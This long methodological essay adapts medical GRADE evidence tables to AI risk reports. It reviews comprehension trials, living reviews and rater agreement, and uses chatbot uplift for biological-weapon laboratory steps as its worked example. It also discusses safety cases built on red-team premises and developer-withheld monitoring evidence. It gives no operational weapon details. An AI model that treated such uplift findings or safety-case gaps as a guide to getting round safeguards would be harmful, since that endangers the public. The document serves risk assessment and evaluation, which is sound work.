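The trial doesn't clearly confirm the two large gains that Carrasco-Labra and colleagues found. Readers of the standard GRADE table did well on risk differences this time, and the three groups understood the effect and its certainty about equally well. Each group had only 41 to 47 people, too few to rule out a gain of 10 points but enough to detect one of 60. The questions or the tables may have differed between the trials. The "What happens" column could still be useful, but authors shouldn't expect it to triple the number of readers who understand a result.

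Participants preferred the alternative GRADE table. They were also more satisfied with tables that gave the "number needed to treat", which is how many people must have a treatment for one more to benefit. The systematic review cited in the 2015 protocol found that people understood this number less well than a relative reduction in risk, so this is another format that readers like but that may not help them.

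Two older trials, both described by Carrasco-Labra and colleagues, support parts of the new design. In one, changes to the format of evidence profiles raised guideline panellists' comprehension of key findings by 5% to 47%. The panellists preferred a risk difference to separate risks for each group, and wanted extra information inside the table rather than in notes. The other trial tested plain-language summaries. 53% of readers understood the summaries that gave numbers as well as sentences about the effect and the quality of the evidence, compared with 18% for those that gave sentences alone. Tables should therefore keep the numbers next to any plain-language column.

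### Requests for less

Readers usually say they want tables with less in them. In *Enhancing the acceptance and implementation of summary of findings tables*, Carrasco-Labra, Brignardello-Petersen and colleagues showed different formats to clinicians, guideline developers, researchers and policymakers. Participants wanted fewer columns, fewer comments and less text, though most thought the "What happens" column was very valuable.

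Murray and colleagues heard similar requests in their workshops with 30 people who produced evidence summaries or worked on guidelines, mostly in Ireland. Participants wanted one or two pages with few statistics, almost nothing on methods, and links to the full review. Even the methodologists agreed, unlike the Cochrane advisers who had pressed for precision more than a decade earlier.

The workshop participants considered summary-of-findings tables very important for guideline groups. But one participant called the tables "overwhelming" when they covered many outcomes and time points, because readers couldn't tell which ones mattered most. Another suggested dividing long tables into categories. Participants also wanted each summary to state the certainty of the evidence without jargon. One warned that people may take "very low certainty" to mean that a treatment doesn't work.

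The workshop participants gave opinions about design, but none of them had to answer questions using a shorter table. Agreement was also more likely because the discussions started from recommendations in the earlier review by Sharp and colleagues. The requests are most useful for deciding what to cut first. Details of how researchers searched for studies can go in the full report with little loss to most readers, but the baseline risk should stay in the table.

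### Tracking which cells people open

Vitlov and colleagues recorded how people search a table. They recruited 40 experts from Cochrane or the GRADE Working Group, 40 clinicians and 40 health care users, and gave each person four tables online. The headings and the list of outcomes were visible, but every other cell was blurred until someone clicked on it, and blurred again when they opened another. The researchers could therefore see which cells people opened and whether they answered correctly.

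People could answer some questions from a single cell but had to combine two cells for others, for example to compare outcomes. The table below leaves out questions where people only had to reconsider an earlier answer.

| Table | Outcomes (blurred cells) | Questions | Cells needed per question | Most wrong answers on one question | Median score: experts, clinicians, users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
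| 1 (practice) | 2 (12) | 2 | One | About 4% | 2, 2, 2 |
| 2 | 3 (18) | 3 | One | 11% | 3, 3, 3 |
| 3 | 7 (42) | 5 | One or two | About 18% | 5, 5, 4 |
| 4 | 4 (24) | 6 | One or two | 34% | 5, 6, 5 |

Most people in all three groups could find a single number. They did worse when they had to combine cells, and 41 of the 120 answered the hardest question incorrectly. An earlier study by Matas and colleagues (2023) used the same tool with medical students and found a similar pattern. The students spent a median of 72% of their reading time on the cells that held the answers, but often struggled to turn the results into a recommendation.

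Vitlov and colleagues conclude that more complex tables are harder to use, and recommend limiting tables to a few critical outcomes. Their results only partly support this. People made the most errors with the fourth table, but it was little more than half the size of the third, which had seven outcomes, the maximum Cochrane allows. The difference seems to come from the tasks people were given rather than the number of cells. People also reached the hardest questions last, when they may have been tired.

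#### Experts searched better but didn't always score higher

Experts opened fewer cells they didn't need than clinicians or health care users did. On the third table, the medians were 14 for experts, 19 for clinicians and 21.5 for health care users. On the fourth, they were 9, 10.5 and 13.5.

But on the fourth table, the clinicians' median score was 6 out of 6 and the experts' was 5. The difference was of borderline statistical significance, and it doesn't show that clinicians understand these tables better. They may have been more careful, since they spent a median of 338 seconds on the questions, compared with 225 for the experts. Still, the experts' mistakes show that people who make such tables professionally can misread them, so testing a table only on the author's colleagues is not enough.

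#### The comments column

All three groups kept opening the comments column, even for questions that didn't need it. They may have wanted an explanation in words, which would be a reason to include a plain-language column.

However, comments did little to correct mistakes. After the question that 41 people got wrong, the researchers asked everyone to compare their answer with the comment in the table. Only seven said they would change their answer, so at least 34 people kept a wrong one. The comment may not have addressed their particular mistake, but authors shouldn't rely on a comment at the end of a row to correct a misreading of the numbers.

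#### How far to trust the blurred cells

The method probably made the harder questions more difficult than they would be on paper. People could see only one cell at a time, and the question was on a separate screen, so they had to remember the question and the first number while looking for the second. The 34% is therefore a poor estimate of how many readers would fail with a printed table, but the result that combining cells is harder than locating one is more likely to hold.

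The people in the study were also not typical readers. The health care users were highly educated, the clinicians were mostly junior doctors from one Croatian hospital, and everyone worked in English without supervision. The analysis left out 22 people who didn't finish, including 12 health care users. If they gave up because the tables were too difficult, the results make the tables look easier than they are.

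### Rules for a table maker

The table below turns these results into rules. Several rest on a single study, and the last two are remedies that nobody has tested.

| Rule | Evidence | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Give the risk in both groups and the difference between them | 5 of 13 readers misread a difference given without the second risk. In Carrasco-Labra and colleagues' trial, 98% could state the difference when the table gave all three numbers, and 35% when it gave only the two risks | More than one study, but the size of the gain is uncertain |
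| Write the unit in every cell | Readers of the first Cochrane drafts confused what the numbers referred to | Single study, no control group |
| Explain empty cells and spell out abbreviations | The same user tests | Single study, no control group |
| State the effect and its certainty in one sentence, beside the numbers | 88% correct with the new format and 26% with the standard one | Single trial for tables. Morgan and colleagues found no similar gain |
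| Put the main reason beside the rating | 89% correct and 82% without it, which could be chance. Most readers preferred it | Two trials, but mainly on preference |
| If space is short, put the number of participants under the outcome | 95% correct and 98% with a separate column | Single trial |
| If readers will need to compare two cells, give the answer in words | Up to 34% gave wrong answers in Vitlov and colleagues' study | Single study of the problem, remedy untested |
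| Divide a long table into groups of outcomes | A suggestion in Murray and colleagues' workshops | Single study, opinion only |

Differences in table design or in readers' training may explain why the first rule seems to contradict the 2010 decision to drop "9 fewer per 1000". The early draft gave the difference instead of the risk with treatment, so readers expecting a second risk could mistake the difference for it. The 2016 table gave both, each under its own heading. Its readers were also well trained, and about half had a master's or doctoral degree in research methods or epidemiology. Nobody has tested whether the design or the training explains the better result in 2016.

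Here is the Active Site trial's core-sequence result in a row that follows these rules, with the same illustrative rating as before.

| Outcome | Internet only | Chatbots and internet (95% interval) | Difference (95% interval) | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Certainty of evidence | In plain language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence within eight weeks. 153 novices, 1 trial | 66 per 1,000 novices | 52 per 1,000 novices (16 to 173) | 14 fewer per 1,000 novices (50 fewer to 107 more) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | Low: few completions | Chatbots may make little or no difference, but the trial could not rule out more than twice as many completions |

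The last cell combines the effect, the certainty and the upper end of the interval, so readers don't have to gather them from three places. If the table also had a row for cell culture, a sentence below the table could compare the two rows, for example: "The evidence of a gain is stronger for cell culture than for the core sequence."

Authors can test a table on five new readers before publishing it. If a misreading is as common as the one in the first Cochrane test, which 5 of 13 people made, there is about a 90% chance that at least one of the five will make it. Authors should ask these readers to explain each number in their own words, because someone can read "14 fewer per 1,000" aloud correctly and still think it means 14 per 1,000.

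## Building the tables into a report and keeping them current

An AI risk report built on these tables would have one short chapter per risk, each with the same five parts. The table below sketches the chapter on chatbots and biological weapons.

| Part | Contents | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | How someone might use a chatbot to make a weapon, which steps researchers have studied, and what has changed since the last version | One page |
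| Summary-of-findings table | Deaths from an attack (no studies), a novice makes a dangerous pathogen (no studies), the core laboratory sequence, cell culture, and biology problems on a computer | Five rows |
| Claims outside the table | Each claim that can't be a row, with the kind of support it has | Half a page |
| Evidence profile | The separate judgements and notes behind each filled row | Two or three pages, at the back |
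| Record | Version, search date, changes, and the raters with their interests | Half a page, at the back |

The prose comes first because a table can't show how the harm would come about. The list of claims should come straight after the summary table. If it were at the back, busy readers would assume the table's five rows cover everything known about the risk.

| Claim | Kind of support | What the support can't show |
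|---|---|---|
| A model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology protocols | A test of the model working alone | How much a person would gain from using it |
| 2026 models no longer make several mistakes that hampered novices in the Active Site trial | Researchers' reading of transcripts | Whether more novices would succeed |
| About 90% of novices in one study easily got information with potentially harmful uses | Participants' own reports, with no comparator | Whether today's safeguards would stop them |
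| A classifier blocks most misuse attempts | An accuracy table | How well it does against real attackers |
| Few people will attempt an attack | A forecast | Whether the forecast is right |
| The overall risk is acceptable | An argument with many steps | Whether the argument has left something out |

A claim can move from this list to the table. For example, a new laboratory trial could measure how current chatbots affect novices, and that result would replace the evidence from reading transcripts.

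The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, has another way to deal with claims like these. Its authors attach a term such as "high confidence" to individual sentences, based on the quality of the evidence and how well it agrees. When they can estimate a probability, they use terms with fixed meanings, such as "very likely" for at least 90%.

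The IPCC's confidence terms can be applied to almost any sentence, including forecasts and explanations, but readers have to look in the underlying chapter for the reasons behind them. In an AI report, readers could also confuse "low confidence" in the list with "low certainty" in the table a few lines above. It would be safer to describe the support in words, as above, and to use the IPCC's probability terms only for forecasts.

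### Rows as steps in a safety case

A company or regulator deciding whether to release a model needs an overall answer, which no row provides. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, propose that developers give it in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting. "Unlikely" means below a set probability, such as 0.1%. Developers would build the case in six steps:

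1. Define the system and where it will run.
2. List the outcomes that would be unacceptable.
3. Justify the assumptions about the setting, for example that nobody can steal the model.
4. Divide the system into smaller parts.
5. Argue that no part is likely to cause an unacceptable outcome by itself.
6. Argue that the parts are unlikely to cause one together.

The simplest argument for the fifth step is that the model cannot cause the harm, even without safeguards. Clymer and colleagues break this argument into six premises. A "red team" is a group of experts who act as attackers.

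| Premise | Could a row support it? |
|---|---|
| The red team has found the ways to cause a catastrophe with the model | No, this is a judgement |
| A model that fails the chosen test tasks couldn't carry out those plans | Only in part, since this is a question of indirectness |
| The model fails the tasks, even after extra training on them | Yes, with a rate |
| Extra training reliably brings out what the model can do | Yes, by comparing models with and without it |
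| The model will still be incapable later in its period of use | Only for the versions tested so far |
| The red team is about as good at finding plans as real attackers and the model itself | No, this is mostly a judgement |

No table can show that the premises together establish the conclusion. If each of the six premises had an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be only 74%. Developers can combine probabilities assigned to each step, but they can't combine GRADE ratings this way, because "moderate certainty" doesn't correspond to any particular probability. The conclusion could also be wrong even if every row were correct, if the red team missed a way to cause a catastrophe.

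The numbers in a row may also be far too weak to support the argument. A row might show that the risk of an incident is below 0.1% per test run, but the 0.1% in a safety case covers the model's whole period of use, which could include millions of conversations.

Each step in a safety case should cite the row and version it relies on, such as "Biology, row 3, version 1.0". Clymer and colleagues want auditors to keep checking whether a safety case still holds and to withdraw approval if new evidence undermines it. With these citations, auditors would know which steps to recheck when a row changes.

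Clymer and colleagues also recommend reviewing a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Both could cite the same row of the table. For the core sequence, the developer could cite the estimate, and the critic could cite the upper end of its interval.

### Keeping the rows current

An AI risk table can go out of date when new studies appear, as in medicine, but also when developers release new models, because the existing studies become less relevant.

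Studies of AI are appearing quickly. The AI Hub for Education at Stanford University found 20 studies of the causal effects of AI in schools for its March 2026 review and had 52 by its November update. Even that update covered only studies published up to June.

Medical reviewers deal with new studies through living systematic reviews, which they update continually. *Scope, Prospects, and Limitations of Living Systematic Reviews in Medical Literature* explains that these started because a study's results typically took 2.5 to 6.5 years to reach a review, and within two years of publication, 23% of reviews were missing evidence that could change their conclusions.

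The closest medical parallel to AI is a living review of whether e-cigarettes help people stop smoking, because manufacturers keep changing the devices. The early trials were few and tested outdated devices, so the reviewers rated the certainty of evidence for most outcomes low or very low. *Optimizing process and methods for a living systematic review* (Butler, Hartmann-Boyce and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team now keeps the review current. An automatic search runs at the start of each month, and the team screens the results within a week and extracts data from any new study.

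They publish a full update only if the new evidence would change the interpretation or certainty of an outcome, or covers a new kind of person, device or comparison. They aim to publish within three months of the search that triggered the update. If evidence arrives in the meantime that would change a critical outcome, such as a sign of a new serious harm, they stop and include it.

An AI table could have a similar record for each row. The dates and triggers below are illustrative.

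| Item | Entry for the core-sequence row |
|---|---|
| Version | 1.0 |
| Last search | 1 December 2026 |
| Models tested | Leading mid-2025 chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off |
| New-study trigger | A laboratory trial with novices that could change the effect or its rating |
| New-model trigger | A public model that gives clearly better advice on the trial's tasks than the tested ones |
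| Status | Current |

A new trial may change the effect, the interval and every judgement in the profile. A new model leaves the numbers unchanged, but raters have to reconsider indirectness for any question about today's chatbots. They can leave the rating for the trial question as it is, because that question is only about mid-2025 chatbots.

Raters should compare each new model with the models in the trial, not with the previous release. Otherwise, ten small improvements could add up to a large one without setting off the trigger.

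Akl, Khabsa and colleagues (2024), in *Extension of the PRISMA 2020 statement for living systematic reviews (PRISMA-LSR)*, explain that each version of a living review should report its version number, the search schedule, the changes to methods and results since the last version, and any plan to stop updating. Between versions, a short status notice should tell readers whether the authors have found new studies. *Methods and guidance on conducting, reporting, publishing, and appraising living systematic reviews* includes advice to give the review a new citation after major changes, so that citations of the old version aren't mistaken for citations of the new one.

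Authors who change their methods should state whether they also applied the change to the studies already in the review. This rule seems hard to follow, since Akl and colleagues looked for a published example and found none. If raters working on an AI table raised the smallest important difference from 30 to 60 novices per 1,000, they would have to re-rate every row that used the old figure. Otherwise, readers would be comparing ratings made by different standards.

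Keeping tables current is demanding, and more than half of living reviews never publish an update, according to Butler and colleagues. An institute with a small team should therefore update only its most important rows and mark the others with the date of their last search. AI can reduce the work. Bobrovitz et al. (2025), in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, used an AI system to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews in two days, which they estimate would take about 12 work-years by traditional methods.

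Teams can also retire a row. Updates to a living review on delayed antibiotic prescriptions stopped in 2022 because the evidence had become reasonably certain. The evidence behind AI rows will rarely become that certain, but a team could retire a row when nobody can use the tested models any more, which may never happen for models that anyone can download.

### Evidence that developers withhold

A blank cell could mean that nobody has done a study or that a developer has a result and won't publish it, so the two cases need different entries.

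| Situation | Entry in the effect cell | Who could rate the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has done a study | "No study found", with the search date | Nobody |
| A developer has a result that no outsider has seen | "Result exists, withheld by the developer" | Only the developer |
| An outsider has seen the withheld result | "Withheld", with who has seen it and which way it points | The outsider |
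| The developer publishes a rounded result | "More than 100 more per 1,000, exact figure withheld" | Anyone, with less precision |

Whether withheld evidence is more or less favourable than the public evidence can matter more than the exact number. METR's staff thought less of Anthropic's monitoring after seeing examples that the company had left out of its public report. A cell that read only "withheld" would have hidden this, but "withheld, and less favourable than the public evidence, according to METR" would have given readers the most useful part without revealing the examples.

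Outsiders who have seen withheld evidence could publish two certainty ratings, one based on the public evidence and one based on everything they saw. If the ratings and the direction of the effect are the same, the secrecy makes little difference to the conclusion. If either differs, readers know not to rely on the publicly available figures, even though they can't check why.

Each possible rater has a drawback. The developer's staff know the evidence best but have the most to gain from a favourable rating. Outside evaluators are more independent, but they need the developer's permission to see the evidence, and the developer may be able to redact what they write. A government institute could have legal powers to demand evidence, but secrecy rules might stop it from publishing its reasons. An outside evaluator is probably the best choice if its agreement with the developer lets it publish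 the rating and the direction, whatever else the developer redacts.

If no outsider has seen the result, raters should treat the missing result as a sign of possible publication bias and consider lowering the certainty of the published evidence by one level. Developers could avoid this by registering important tests in advance, as Active Site did with its trial, so that they couldn't quietly drop the ones that went badly.

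Some results need to stay secret, for example if they would show attackers which step of a dangerous procedure a model helps with most. That is a good reason to withhold the details of a task, but usually a weaker reason to withhold how many people completed it.

### How well raters agree

Two people using GRADE often rate the same evidence differently. In *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence*, Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013) asked 15 members of the GRADE Working Group and 10 students of research methods to rate 16 outcomes. When participants rated by general impression, reliability for two raters (where 1 means perfect agreement) was 0.27 among the members and 0.31 among the students. With GRADE, it rose to 0.72 and 0.66.

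This is a large improvement, but several of the researchers had helped develop GRADE. Participants also always gave their general impression first, so some of the gain could have come from looking at the evidence a second time. The scores seem to describe the average of two people's ratings, because they rise with three and four raters as the reliability of an average would. If so, the reliability of a single rater would be only about 0.5.

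Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012), in *From the Trenches*, found less agreement among experienced reviewers working on their own reviews. Kappa, on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.44 for the overall rating in a review of treatments for infants' lung infections and 0.18 in a review of pain relief for hip fractures. For a third review, they could calculate only the percentage agreement, which was 58%.

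Raters agreed least on imprecision, with a kappa of about 0.2 in all three reviews. They often had no agreed figure for the smallest difference that mattered, and sometimes had no pooled estimate with a confidence interval. They also disagreed about what "very low" meant, since some thought it should apply only when there was no evidence.

AI evidence is likely to cause the same problems. In *Interrater reliability of grading strength of evidence varies with the complexity*, Berkman, Lohr and colleagues (2013) found that reviewers agreed less when they couldn't pool the results. They were especially concerned about evidence that mixed randomised and non-randomised studies, measured an outcome in different ways, or seemed to show no difference. Much of the research on uplift and persuasion has at least one of these features.

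Training seems to help people apply GRADE more consistently. Dorneles, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of an online course on agreement rates*, tested Brazilian researchers before and after an eight-week GRADE course. The 48 who finished agreed more with each other and with a standard answer after the course, but 17 others dropped out and there was no control group.

More raters would also improve reliability, but asking them to agree on a rating may not. In Mustafa and colleagues' study, reliability rose to about 0.8 with four raters, but consensus ratings by pairs were no more reliable than separate ones. At least two people should therefore rate each row of an AI report independently, and the report should print their ratings when they differ. An entry such as "Low (one rater: moderate)" takes little space and shows readers that the rating was a close call.

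*PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting reviews, recommends that authors state how many people rated the certainty of the evidence, whether they worked independently and how they settled disagreements.

### The raters' interests

Raters who agree may still share a bias. A developer's employees have a financial interest in a finding that its models are safe. Outside evaluators may worry that they will lose access to the next model if they give a harsh rating. Researchers who raise money to study a danger have a reason to keep it looking serious.

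It would be hard to find raters who understand the evidence and have no stake in what it shows, so the raters should have different interests. For a row about a developer's own model, one rater could come from the developer and another from an organisation that takes no money from it. If both give the same rating, readers have more reason to trust it.

Akl and colleagues ask teams writing living reviews to report their competing interests for every version and explain how they managed them. This matters in AI because people move between companies, governments and evaluators, so an author who was independent for version 1 may work for the developer by version 3.

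### Software that rates certainty

The GRADE Working Group plans to automate part of the work. *AI-enabled GRADE* (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) describes GRADErater, an official tool that applies a set of decision rules to each of the reasons for rating down. It is meant to support human raters, and human oversight is one of its seven principles. The developers have put a first version online and are evaluating its rules and interface. They then plan to refine it, seek the group's formal approval, and later add generative AI. The tool rates evidence on the effects of interventions, so it wouldn't help with forecasts or with rates that have no comparator.

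Earlier tools had mixed results:

- Llewellyn, Whittington and colleagues (2015), in *The Use of Bayesian Networks to Assess the Quality of Evidence*, turned GRADE into a checklist whose answers feed a statistical model. Two people using it agreed well with each other (kappa 0.79), but one user's ratings matched those of a GRADE expert poorly (0.35), even after the team had adjusted the tool to fix mismatches in the same 15 reviews.
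- Šuster, Baldwin and colleagues, in *Automating Quality Assessment of Medical Evidence in Systematic Reviews*, trained a model on 13,440 ratings from Cochrane reviews. They scored it with F1, which counts both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect result. The model scored 0.5 at choosing among the four levels and 0.74 at separating high or moderate from low or very low.
- *Toward automating GRADE classification* (2025) reports a tool that gave the same rating as human reviewers for 63% of 115 Cochrane reviews (kappa 0.44).
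- Kamso, Whittle and colleagues (2026), in *A semi-automated approach facilitated the assessment of the certainty of evidence*, used decision rules in two living reviews. The overall ratings matched the human consensus for 96% of comparisons with more than one study and for all comparisons with only one.

The last result looks far better than the others, but the raters saw the software's suggestion before they decided, which probably made them more likely to agree with it. The task was also easier, because 292 of the 374 comparisons had only one study, so there was no inconsistency to judge, and people had already rated how indirect each study was.

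The tools do best on the judgements that matter least for AI. Šuster and colleagues' model scored 0.78 on risk of bias and 0.75 on imprecision, but only 0.3 to 0.4 on inconsistency, indirectness and publication bias. Indirectness is the main weakness of most AI risk evidence, and a tool trained on medical reviews has had no training in judging whether evidence about a mid-2025 chatbot applies to a late-2026 one.

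Current AI models may do better than these tools. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development* (Altammami, Ares-Rufo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 47 studies published up to the end of 2025, and the models have improved since. None of the studies tested automation inside a working guideline programme. In both studies that compared language models with people at scoring the quality of medical guidelines, the models gave higher scores than the people did.

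Generous ratings would be a particular problem if a company's model rated the evidence on that company's products. Anthropic's August risk report already includes a review by Claude. A report that uses AI ratings should name the model and its developer, and preferably include a second rating from another company's model.

People would still have to make the most disputed choices. Guyatt, whose group is building a separate tool, lists in *GRADE Meets AI* (2026) what the reviewer must specify, including the question, the source of the baseline risk and the smallest difference that matters. There is no agreed figure for that difference in laboratory uplift, and software can only apply the figure a reviewer gives it.

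### A trial with readers of AI policy

Rosenbaum, Opiyo, Carrasco-Labra, Morgan and their colleagues all used medical topics in their trials of summary-of-findings tables. A trial with officials who work on AI could be fairly cheap, since it needs only a few pages of text and an online questionnaire.

The trial would randomly assign readers to one of three versions of the chapter on chatbots and biological weapons:

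1. The page of prose, with the results and the words about confidence spread through it, as in current reports.
2. The same page plus a short text summary of the main results.
3. The same page plus a summary-of-findings table with the same facts as the text summary.

The main comparison would be between the second and third versions, because it separates the effect of the table from the effect of having a summary. Comparing each of them with the first version would show whether either is better than what officials get now.

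Participants should be people who read or write briefings on AI for governments, legislatures or regulators. They would keep the chapter in front of them while they answered five questions:

| Question | What it tests |
|---|---|
| How many novices in 1,000 complete the core sequence with chatbots, and how many without? | Finding a number |
| Does the low rating mean that the danger is small, that the evidence is weak, or both? | Confusing certainty with risk |
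| Is the evidence of a gain stronger for cell culture or for the core sequence? | Comparing rows |
| Which of these outcomes has nobody studied? | Noticing empty rows |
| What, if anything, would you ask the developer to do? | Decisions |

The second question should be the primary outcome, since confusing certainty with risk could do the most harm. The last question has no correct answer, so the researchers could give half of each group a version with high certainty ratings and the other half a version with low ones. If the table helps officials use the ratings, requests should differ more between the two versions among people who read the table than among those who read the text. The researchers would need to tell participants afterwards which ratings were invented.

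The number of participants needed depends on how large a gain the researchers want to detect. Suppose 60% answer the primary question correctly with the text summary. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 75% with the table, the trial would need about 150 people per group, or 450 in total. Detecting a rise from 70% to 80% would take about 290 per group.

Recruitment would be the hardest part. At the 0.7% response rate in Spohn and colleagues' experiment, recruiting 450 participants would take about 64,000 invitations, possibly far more than the number of people who work on AI policy. Government AI institutes and parliamentary research services could help by running the trial during a staff training day.

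If the researchers could reach only about 155 officials, each official could read chapters on three different risks, one in each format and in random order. This would give roughly the same chance of detecting a 15-point gain. However, someone who learns what "low certainty" means from a table may use that knowledge when reading a later prose chapter, which would make the table look less useful than it is. The researchers should therefore also report separate results for the first chapter each person read.

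They should register the primary question in advance and have someone who didn't design the table write the questions. They should also test the questions on a few officials first, to make sure people can't answer them simply by copying a number from a cell.
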